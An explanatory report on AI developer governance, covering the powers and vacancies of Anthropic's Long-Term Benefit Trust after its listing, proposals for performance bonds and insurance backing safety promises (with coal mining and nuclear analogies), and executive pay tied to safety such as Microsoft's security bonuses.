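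AI Lab Watch's earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The site later read the certificate, reported no major flaws in it, and counted that as slightly good news. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could terminate it.

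A high threshold protects the Trust well when shareholders are divided. If some of them dislike one director or want a different strategy, 85 percent is very hard to reach. But if the trustees were blocking a release that would add $100 billion to the company's value, every shareholder would gain from overruling them in proportion to his stake, and most of the usual difficulty of assembling a large majority would disappear. The threshold therefore protects the Trust least when a great deal of money depends on a risky decision, which is the kind of case Anthropic created the Trust for.

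A trust that nobody could overrule would rely entirely on the judgment of a few people. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls choosing five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The trustees might elect incompetent directors, or become so cautious that Anthropic lost its position to less careful developers. A good failsafe would let someone correct such failures without letting those who profit from a dangerous release remove the people opposing it. Giving the power to a court or a regulator might do this, but Anthropic gave it to shareholders.

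### Elections and vacancies

The trustees were slow to use their main power, which is to elect directors. They were due to elect the first in September 2023 but did not announce their choice until May 2024, when they named the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps. By November 2024 they had the right to elect three of the five directors, and a revised certificate raised this to four of seven in February 2026. Their directors did not form a majority until April 14, 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust's other directors were Kreps, the Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

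The trustees had therefore held the right to elect a majority of the board for about 17 months before the directors they had chosen made up a majority. During that time Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and the trustees are not publicly known to have objected. They may have agreed with Anthropic's reasons. But this was the company's most important safety commitment, and if the trustees disagreed, they had not yet elected a majority of the board.

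The Trust's majority on the board lasted less than seven weeks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kreps resigned in May and that the trustees had still not replaced him on October 7. This left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trustees still had the right to control the board, but while the seat stayed empty the directors could split evenly, and the certificate gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

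The trustees had trouble filling their own seats too.

| Date | Change among the trustees | Trustees in office afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic names Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | 5 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, joins Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive | 3 |
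| October 2026 | The astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The most notable departure is Christiano, the alignment researcher who now serves on OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the current four built a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Stubbs has led large scientific projects, and Bernanke's experience of financial crises may help him recognize when an institution is hiding a risk. But to challenge management's reading of a dangerous test result, the trustees would probably need advice from experts who do not work for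 Anthropic.

The prospect of a job at Anthropic could also weaken a trustee's independence. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, as a trustee. Seven months later he became the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. Still, the rule against owning shares removes a trustee's financial interest only while he serves. A trustee who hopes for a senior position at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and the publicly known rules set no waiting period between the two roles.

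No public evidence shows that the Trust has reversed, delayed or altered a decision by Anthropic's management. Trustees advise in private, so they may have influenced decisions without outsiders knowing. Directors may also behave differently because trustees chose them. OpenAI's safety committee looked equally inactive until its chair testified in court that it had requested two delays. Nobody has questioned Anthropic's trustees under oath in public, and the company has not published which advice it accepted or rejected.

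### Votes in the listed company

The listing brought in many new shareholders but gave them very little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters: 49.9 percent of the votes in total | Yes |
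| F | A company owned by the seven cofounders (one share) | General matters: 50.1 percent of the votes | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the cofounders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General matters include electing the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders can fill those seats alone, so they and the trustees together elect the whole board. Public shareholders normally cannot affect the outcome of a vote, and the company warned them of this in its registration statement.

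Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. By that ratio, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, but they control just over half of the general vote. They will keep that control even if they give away most of their shares, as they have pledged to do, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

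A majority of the remaining founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if public and other ordinary shareholders backed a proposal by 60 to 40, the founders' share would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass. With all seven founders in place, including the two Amodei siblings, four can decide how to vote. The share lapses only after there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three remained, two of them could cast 50.1 percent of the votes.

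Once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders would then need several years to replace the directors they elect. The Trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trustees will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees now share power with a group that includes the chief executive. Later they would face only scattered shareholders, who could fill at most three of seven seats, so the quality of the trustees would matter much more than it does now.

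Large investors have less formal power than their holdings suggest. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives Amazon's stake as 14.6 percent and Google's as 13.4 percent, all or nearly all in shares that carry no vote on general matters. However, Microsoft helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023 without a vote. Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these contracts to pressure the company, but directors who wanted to halt a major product would have to consider them.

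The listing also affected the Trust in smaller ways. Because the trustees elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board committee that handles nominations and governance. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee. As far as is publicly known, the committee cannot veto their choice, but Amodei learns whom they have in mind and has a chance to object. The trustees can fill only three of the Trust's four board seats without an additional approval.

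### Who can end the Trust's powers?

Published accounts seem to contradict one another, mostly because they describe different documents. In 2023 Anthropic and its lawyers said that a supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Loops, reading the certificate as amended in September 2026, found no provision letting shareholders override the Trust. Shareholders could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the trustees agreed. Three weeks later Mowshowitz read the registration statement and concluded that the founders, acting with the employees, can overrule the Trust.

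The first two accounts are compatible. The thresholds in the 2024 certificate were requirements for amending it, in addition to the board's approval, and did not by themselves let shareholders bypass the trustees. AI Lab Watch had noticed then that the Class T share seemed to last until the trustees chose to convert it, though the site doubted its own reading. Delaware law also ordinarily gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. A failsafe that works without the trustees therefore has to be written into the certificate or the trust agreement in advance. Loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which might restrict how the trustees choose directors, was not public either.

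Mowshowitz was describing the rules for the listed company. Loops had expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the listing, and Anthropic did. It had to replace the old thresholds because two of the three groups they counted held preferred shares, and the new structure consists of common stock. Employees could not have had a role under the September certificate because Anthropic created their Class E shares only with the listing. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says these shares vote on "specified protections," which fits Mowshowitz's reading that overruling the trustees requires the employees' agreement. Stokel-Walker also reported that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

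| Source | Rules described | Who could change the Trust's powers against the trustees' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Morley and colleagues | The original documents of 2023 | A supermajority of shareholders |
| AI Lab Watch | The certificate of 2024 | Shareholders who met the thresholds, if 75 percent of directors agreed |
| loops | The certificate of September 2026 | Nobody under the certificate; probably a large majority of shareholders under the trust agreement |
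| Mowshowitz | The listed company, as set out in October 2026 | The founders together with the employees |

If Mowshowitz is right, the failsafe has passed from investors to insiders. This better protects the Trust from investors who want faster profits, since outside shareholders couldn't change its rights without the founders' support, even if they all agreed. But the Trust is also a weaker check on the founders, two of whom run the company. Under the old thresholds, they needed outside investors' support to change the Trust's rights, and now they would need the support of people who work for them.

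Anthropic said its provisions for ending the Class T share would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This safeguard is limited, because without the Trust no independent body would choose directors for their willingness to put the mission first.

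The trust agreement's secrecy made all of this harder to judge. Four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the Trust's rules were still undisclosed and that the Trust could block important decisions. The registration statement, as Popular AI noted, gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they would normally have to block decisions through the directors they elect.

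### If the trustees tried to stop a release

Suppose a new Anthropic model gives dangerous help in a test on biological weapons. Amodei believes new safeguards have solved the problem and plans to release the model in three weeks, but the trustees think the safeguards are unproven and want him to wait. Anthropic said in 2023 it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions, but it gave careful testing of models for catastrophic risks as an example of what the trustees should protect.

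The trustees first have to find out about the disagreement in time. They might hear of it at a board meeting or ask for the test results, which Anthropic could hardly justify withholding. They could then advise Amodei to delay. He might agree, since a public quarrel with a former head of the Federal Reserve would embarrass a newly listed company, but they cannot order him to stop if he refuses.

They would next turn to the board, which supervises the chief executive. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to refer such a release to the directors. But the directors could take up the question themselves and order management to wait. The result would depend on the four seats the Trust fills. In the cases below, the three other directors support the release, and the tie-breaking rule from September 2026 still applies.

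| The Trust's four seats | Votes to wait | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four directors agree with the trustees | 4 | 3 | The release stops |
| One seat is empty and three directors agree | 3 | 3 | Amodei breaks the tie and the release goes ahead |
| One director sides with management | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead unless the trustees replace him |

Directors elected by the Trust do not have to follow its instructions. They owe their duties to the company, and they could honestly conclude that Amodei is right. Narasimhan and Liddell, who sit on the board's safety and risk committee, might know more about the test than the trustees do. If the trustees still disagreed, they could remove a director and elect someone else. Three weeks is very little time for this, given that they left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. If the director held the seat that needs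 an additional approval, and the approval did not come, the board would be tied again.

Even if the trustees succeed and the new majority orders a delay, Amodei could release the model anyway or threaten to resign. The board could then dismiss him as chief executive, but it could not take away the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote, which they could use to return him to the board as a director. It also could not easily replace the engineers who run Anthropic's models if they followed him.

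OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 when the staff threatened to leave. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, Anthropic's employees would not need to threaten to leave, because they could join the founders in voting to overrule the Trust. They own shares too, and many would lose money if the release failed or the company fell into disorder. But they might refuse. Many signed the July statement on slowing AI development, and some joined Anthropic because of its safety promises. Founders who wanted to release a model that had plainly failed its test would have to justify that choice to employees who understood the result.

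The trustees therefore have to learn of the danger, agree among themselves, win over the board, get management to obey and survive an attempt to overrule them. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success, a figure made up for illustration, they would stop the release about one time in three. They might still influence Amodei without completing all five steps. A one-in-three chance of losing his job could persuade a chief executive to accept a two-month delay. A listed company must also promptly disclose changes to its board, so investors and officials would soon learn that something was wrong. The trustees would have far less influence over a release that the founders and most of the staff supported, particularly if one of the trustees' board seats were empty.

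## Could developers post money against their promises?

A developer could post a performance bond when it makes a safety promise, setting aside money that it would lose if it broke the promise. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, a bond could discourage a dangerous release even if nobody inside the company objected. American coal companies have had to post such bonds for decades, and nuclear operators share a related system of insurance. No developer of the most capable AI models appears to have put up money in this way.

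### How a bond would work

Suppose a developer promises not to release its next model until a named outside laboratory has tested whether the model can help make biological weapons and published a passing score. The developer deposits $700 million with a trust company, which invests the money in government debt. The agreement specifies the test and the passing score, names a charity that will receive the money if the developer breaks the promise, and appoints a panel to settle disputes.

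If the developer releases the model without a passing score, the charity complains to the panel, which hears both sides and rules within 60 days. If the panel finds a breach, the trust company pays the charity. Otherwise the developer gets its deposit back with interest a year after the release. The delay allows time to discover a hidden breach, for example if the developer gave the laboratory a weaker version of the model.

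The trust company should take instructions only from the panel, so that the developer and the charity cannot agree privately to release the money.

Posting money against a promise is a form of escrow, in which a neutral party holds the money until someone establishes whether the promise was kept. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes two alternatives that coal companies use. In a surety bond, a company pays a surety firm to guarantee its promise. In a self-bond, the company promises to pay out of its own funds. Insurance and catastrophe bonds, which can look similar, pay out when harm occurs, whether or not anyone broke a promise.

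| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | What triggers payment | What the developer then loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The developer, in advance | A breach | The deposit |
| Surety bond | A surety firm, after the breach | A breach | The same sum, since sureties normally demand repayment |
| Self-bond | The developer, after the breach | A breach | Whatever it can still pay |
| Compulsory liability insurance | An insurer | A valid claim for harm | Its deductible, and perhaps higher premiums later |
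| Catastrophe bond | Investors, in advance | A defined disaster | Little beyond the regular payments it already makes |

Insurance and catastrophe bonds help ensure that victims receive compensation, but they do this by moving the loss away from the developer. They encourage caution only if insurers or investors charge careless developers more, or refuse to cover them.

### How large would the bond have to be?

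Suppose that releasing the model ten weeks early would bring in an extra $50 million a week, or $500 million in all, and that the panel has an 80 percent chance of establishing the breach. For the expected loss to exceed the gain, the bond must be more than $625 million ($500 million ÷ 0.8). If nobody else held the money and the developer had only promised to pay, with a one-in-four chance of avoiding payment after losing the case, the stake would have to be more than $833 million.

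The $700 million deposit is no longer enough once the early release is worth more than $560 million, which takes just over 11 weeks at $50 million a week. Someone would therefore have to recalculate the bond as the developer's revenue grew. Coal regulators generally do this at least every two and a half years, but they can ask for more money too late. In 2014 Utah's regulator asked an operator to add about $195,000 to a $445,000 bond, but the operator had already gone bankrupt and never paid.

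A bond cannot cover more damage than the developer can pay for. Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion, and releasing an untested model has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million, even if it forfeits everything. If the release would earn it $1 billion, it can still expect to gain by going ahead. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) makes the general point that a company's solvency limits its liability in practice.

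A bond tied to the developer's conduct avoids part of this problem. To deter the untested release, the bond only has to exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.8, or $1.25 billion, which this developer can afford. It would still pay for less than a tenth of 1 percent of the damage if the disaster happened anyway. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, so no private deposit could compensate the victims of a comparable disaster. A bond on conduct would also fail to deter a developer that expected one release to be worth more than everything it owned.

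### Coal mines

Under a 1977 federal law, coal operators must restore the land they mine and post a bond that pays for the work if they don't. In 2017 regulators held about $10.2 billion, of which 76 percent was surety bonds, 12 percent was cash and other collateral, and 12 percent was self-bonds. Operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money was enough to restore the land in about 52 percent of cases, or about 70 percent of those with a known result. It was too little in 22 percent, and regulators did not yet know about the rest.

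These figures measure how well the bonds paid for damage, but not how many operators restored their land to get their money back, which matters more for a safety promise.

Some shortfalls arose because operators departed from their approved plans, and others because nobody had included water pollution in the estimate. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the first bond never covers the cost of treating it. A bond sized to the harm a developer expected from its model would have the same gap, because a developer that expected a disaster would presumably not release the model.

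Self-bonding caused the most trouble. An operator with a history of solvency could qualify if it had an "A" credit rating, $20 million of fixed assets in the United States or a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth, but states often knew only about the bonds they had accepted themselves. Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, three of the country's largest coal companies, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The federal mining regulator put their self-bonds at about $2 billion, while Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) gave a total of $3.6 billion, based on securities filings.

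In 2015 Wyoming ordered one operator to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the operator went bankrupt before doing so. The state let it keep mining without a valid bond, reasoning that a company was more likely to pay for restoring a mine that was still working. In return, Wyoming received a priority claim of $61 million in case the company was liquidated. The operator replaced the bond about 17 months after the order. By October 2017 all three bankrupt companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, so taxpayers may have avoided a large bill.

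Taxpayers did worse where coal companies had self-insured against claims for black lung disease. Three such companies went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016. GAO reported that they had posted $27.4 million in collateral, about 3% of the estimated $865 million in benefits that a federal fund then had to take over.

A self-bond is weakest when the public needs it, because the financial trouble that leads a company to break its promise also leaves it unable to pay. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds for coal mines. The federal government had already ended them in 2001 for hardrock mines, which produce metals such as copper and gold.

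### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what nuclear operators could owe the public after an accident and required them to carry cover up to the cap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power.

The operator of a damaged plant first draws on $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million for each reactor. Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates the total as

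95 reactors × $158 million + $500 million = $15.5 billion

A possible 5 percent surcharge on the reactor payments would raise this to about $16.3 billion. Trout and colleagues describe a third layer, provided by the government, above the industry's share. Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, so they don't have to leave $15 billion idle. They also have a reason to care about safety at one another's plants, since each would have to pay for an accident at any of them.

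Six AI developers could build a second layer of the same size if each agreed to pay up to $2.5 billion. That would be a lot for a smaller developer, but the whole pool would equal less than 0.2 percent of American losses from COVID-19. Price-Anderson is also a better model for compensating victims than for enforcing promises, because an operator that cut corners but had no accident would owe the pool nothing.

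### Insurers' exclusions and developers' own funds

Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Trout and colleagues report that large insurers such as W. R. Berkley also filed exclusions, and that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of these forms. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Some specialist policies cover AI risks, but in mid-2026 they paid at most $50 million.

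Most of these policies protect businesses that use AI, and developers need far more cover. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors before its listing that a catastrophic incident could cost more than insurers can pay, and that its insurance had not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

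OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money or creating a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive is safer than a coal company's self-bond because it keeps the money separate from the rest of the business. But the developer would still own the insurer meant to judge its risks, and the captive would pay legal claims rather than penalize the developer for breaking a promise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes and would not let developers meet the requirement with a captive alone.

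### Proposals for AI

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes the best-known financial pledge in AI governance. Developers would commit to donate a significant share of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. They would sign before they had a serious prospect of such profits, when the promise would cost them little.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) added the pledge to a model of companies racing to build powerful AI, where it reduces the prize they compete for. Suppose that cutting corners raises a company's chance of winning $1 trillion from 20 to 25 percent, which is worth $50 billion on average. If the company has pledged to donate half the prize and places no value on the donation, that gain falls to $25 billion, so it has less reason to cut corners but still has some.

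The windfall clause is a useful model for a bond because auditors can measure profits, and a contract could name recipients with the right to sue. However, a pledge that costs little to sign reveals little about the signer, and signatories would have a strong incentive to escape it once the profits arrived. OpenAI removed its profit caps well before that point. A windfall clause would need to bar signatories from changing it without the consent of someone who represented the recipients.

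AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would deposit money in a separate company, and developers would pay them for bearing the risk. After a defined AI disaster, the deposit would cover some of the damage. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the deposit per year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty:

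2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a deposit of $350 million to $500 million. Each developer's rate would depend partly on an independent index of safety practices, so careful developers would pay less.

A lower rate would probably have little effect on a release decision. If a good rating cut the rate on $100 million of cover from 14 to 10 percent, the developer would save $4 million a year, but in the example above it could gain $500 million by releasing the model early. The audits and public disclosures that investors would demand might matter more than the discount. AI Frontiers also suggests that regulators could make the bonds a condition of a license, in which case a developer that investors refused to cover could not operate.

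*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes the absence of such bonds to the lack of an accepted event to trigger payment. An outage at a developer, for example, may have little to do with its customers' losses. Trout and colleagues are also doubtful, because developers know much more about their models than investors do. Someone would still have to assess each developer's risks in detail before investors could price a bond sensibly.

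*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the developers. The insurer would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Developers would have money at risk in one another's conduct, much as nuclear operators do. The paper's three authors work for a company that sets standards for AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Expelling one of the largest members would also be awkward in a mutual with only a few, and the members could loosen the standards if they all wanted to.

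### Why has no developer posted a bond?

A bond is expensive even for a developer that keeps its promise. If the $700 million would earn 12 percent in the business but earns 4 percent in government debt, the deposit costs $56 million a year. A 5 percent chance that the panel wrongly finds a breach adds an expected loss of $35 million, for a total of $91 million. The developer should volunteer to post the bond only if being trusted is worth more than that. A surety bond might cost less, but the surety firm would want to examine the developer's plans and might ask for collateral.

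So far, nobody with enough influence has made posting a bond a condition of trusting a developer. The White House accord has no penalties, and customers have not publicly demanded more. A developer that posted a bond alone would bear a cost that its rivals avoided.

A short bond on a simple promise would be much cheaper. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Each could deposit $100 million, which it would forfeit if it had not published a signed contract by that date. A company that met the deadline would get its money back within weeks and lose only a little interest.

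### Objections and replies

A promise to release "only safe models" would be too vague to support a bond. A bond could depend on a public act, such as releasing a model before the laboratory has reported. But developers might then look for conduct just outside the definition. Some coal companies leave mines idle to postpone restoring the land, according to a letter from House Natural Resources Committee Democrats. A developer might similarly give thousands of customers "preview access" and deny that this was a release. The agreement would have to define release by who can use the model, whatever the developer calls it.

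Penalizing the discovery of a dangerous ability would also be a mistake, because it would give the developer a reason to avoid finding one. Anthropic had that incentive under its old promise to pause. The penalty should fall on a developer that skips the outside test or releases a model that failed it. For harder cases, AI Frontiers suggests moving money into escrow after a measurable technical failure and paying it out only once a court confirms liability. This protects developers from false alarms, though victims might wait years.

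The panel might also favor the developer, particularly if the developer chose its members or might later employ them. An arbitration body could appoint the panel instead and pay its members the same fee whichever way they ruled. The agreement could bar them from working for the developer for several years and require them to publish their reasons. Wyoming's experience shows a different danger. Its regulator had a sensible motive for not enforcing the self-bond, because enforcement might have closed the mine and left the land unrestored. Cash in escrow reduces this problem because the developer has already parted with the money. Forfeiting $700 million would be unlikely to bankrupt a company worth hundreds of billions.

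A compulsory bond could shut out small companies that cannot spare $700 million. But a small company usually has less to gain from an early release, so it may need a smaller bond. If releasing early would earn it $8 million, a bond of just over $10 million would be enough at the same 80 percent chance of enforcement. Several coal states offer another solution, a bond pool, in which an operator posts less than the full cost of restoration and pays a fee on each ton of coal it mines. A pool makes bonding more affordable but also reduces what each member loses by its own breach. Federal rules require these systems to preserve a "substantial economic incentive" to restore the land, but they do not define the phrase.

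Neither solution fully answers the objection, since a small developer's model could be as dangerous as a large one's. A bond of $10 million might deter an early release, but it would compensate almost nobody. If lawmakers wanted small developers to compete and victims to be fully compensated, they would have to get the rest of the money from the industry or from taxpayers.

Finally, a developer might treat the bond as a fee. If it gains $1.5 billion by releasing early and loses $700 million, its executives may feel they have paid for the right to do so. A larger bond would help, but the agreement can also state that forfeiting the bond does not buy permission. A coal operator that forfeits its bond must still restore the land if the money falls short. The agreement could likewise require a developer to withdraw the model after a breach and post a larger bond before releasing another. A court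 would have to enforce the withdrawal, and it might act too late if the model had already caused damage or people had copied it.

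## Is anyone's pay tied to safety?

If a developer forfeited a $700 million bond, its shareholders would lose money, but the executives who ordered the release might still collect their bonuses. A pay contract can make those executives bear some of the loss. Microsoft is the only large AI company publicly known to have tied its leaders' pay to anything close to a safety promise. A small part of what they earn depends on a cybersecurity measure.

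### Options, deferral and clawbacks

A bonus metric is a measured result, such as a security audit score, that decides part of an annual payment. With deferral, the company waits several years to pay and can cancel the payment in the meantime. A clawback lets the company recover money an executive already received. A company can also owe executives part of their pay as a debt, such as a pension, so that they lose money if the company collapses.

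Most technology executives earn far more from shares and share options than from bonuses. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises above that price, but its value cannot fall below zero. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy 10 million shares at $100 each, and a new model has just failed a safety test. If she holds the model back, the share price settles at $110. If she releases it, there is a 50% chance that it succeeds and the share price rises to $150, and a 50% chance that it causes a serious accident and the share price falls to $40.

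Shareholders should want her to wait, since a release leaves them with $95 a share on average. But her options pay $50 a share if the release succeeds and nothing if there is an accident, so releasing is worth $250 million to her on average, while waiting is worth only $100 million. If an accident would take two years to happen, she could cash in her options at $150 a share before then and collect $500 million whether or not it happened.

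| How the company pays her | Average value if she waits | Average value if she releases |
|---|---|---|
| Options she can cash in before any accident | $100 million | $500 million |
| Options she must hold for three years | $100 million | $250 million |
| The same options, with an 80 percent chance that the board cancels them for breaking the promise | $100 million | $50 million |
| 10 million ordinary shares, held for three years | $1.1 billion | $950 million |

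Deferral halves the reward for releasing the model but does not change her choice, because the options still don't expose her to losses. With options, she waits only if a breach can make her forfeit them. Ordinary shares also make her wait, but only because the accident is so expensive for the company. If most of the harm fell on outsiders and the share price dropped only to $90, a release would bring shareholders $120 on average, so shares would also give her a reason to release.

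Debt works differently, because the company would owe her the same amount however well it did. If it owed her $100 million, and an accident that bankrupted it left creditors with 30 cents on the dollar, releasing the model would reduce the average value of her claim to $65 million. In *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance During the Crisis*, Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more of this debt relative to their shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default in the financial crisis. This may be because cautious banks attracted cautious executives. An AI developer might also do great harm while staying solvent, in which case its executives would be paid in full.

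Some direct evidence suggests that stock options make products less safe. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) found in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* that companies that paid their chief executives more in options had more product safety problems. The link was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company, so it may also be weaker at the several leading AI developers run by their founders.

Since late 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have policies for clawing back bonuses that were calculated from financial results the company later had to correct. The requirement does not extend to unsafe products, or to shares that an executive earns just by staying in the job. A board can go further, as Wells Fargo's did in 2017 when it took back about $75 million more from two former executives after staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. The directors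 were under unusual pressure to act, because regulators had already fined the bank and Congress had questioned its chief executive in public.

### Microsoft's security bonuses

In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials by breaking into Microsoft's cloud service. A federal review board concluded in spring 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. By then the company had started the Secure Future Initiative, a program to improve its defenses. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024 describes the program as a response to changing threats. In May 2024 the company announced that senior leaders' pay would depend partly on meeting its security goals.

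In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that from July, a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend only on cybersecurity, as judged by the board's compensation committee. Executives can therefore lose money over poor security, but a few directors decide whether they do, and nobody outside the company can contest that decision.

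The largest known penalty came before the new rule took effect. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 percent, to $79.1 million, because his stock awards had grown.

Fintool, a financial data service, breaks down the following year's bonus. Nadella's target was $7.5 million. Financial results counted for 70 percent of it and scored 117 percent. Operational results, made up of security, culture, and a category for products, customers and stakeholders, counted for 30 percent and scored 151.67 percent. The bonus was therefore

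$7.5 million × (0.7 × 1.17 + 0.3 × 1.5167) = $9.555 million

If security made up a third of the operational part, as Smith described, it accounted for 10 percent of the target, or $750,000. The combined score does not show how security scored by itself. If it scored the same as the other two categories, a zero on security instead would have cost Nadella about $1.1 million, just over 1 percent of his $96.4 million total pay. The pay cut he requested in 2024 was nearly five times that $1.1 million.

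An annual score can also come too early. In July 2025, days after the bonus year ended, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and broke into hundreds of organizations. The flaws were already in the software during the bonus year. If Microsoft had deferred the security part of the bonus for three years, the directors could have revised the score. Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026. The Next Web's *Microsoft nominates Stripe’s Collison to its board and trims Nadella’s pay* (2026) gives a 5 percent fall in Xbox content revenue as one reason for his lower cash bonus.

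Tying bonuses to security may still matter inside Microsoft. Senior people compete over small differences in their scores, and a manager who has to explain a poor score to the board may give security more attention than the money alone would justify. But the company introduced the bonus rule together with new security staff, new engineering requirements and security goals for every employee, so it is hard to tell how much the rule contributed.

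### Does safety-linked pay prevent accidents?

The best-known warning about tying pay to safety comes from oil drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by Transocean, killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The next year Transocean told shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance" in its history. Safety counted for a quarter of its executives' bonuses, and they received about two-thirds of the maximum for that portion.

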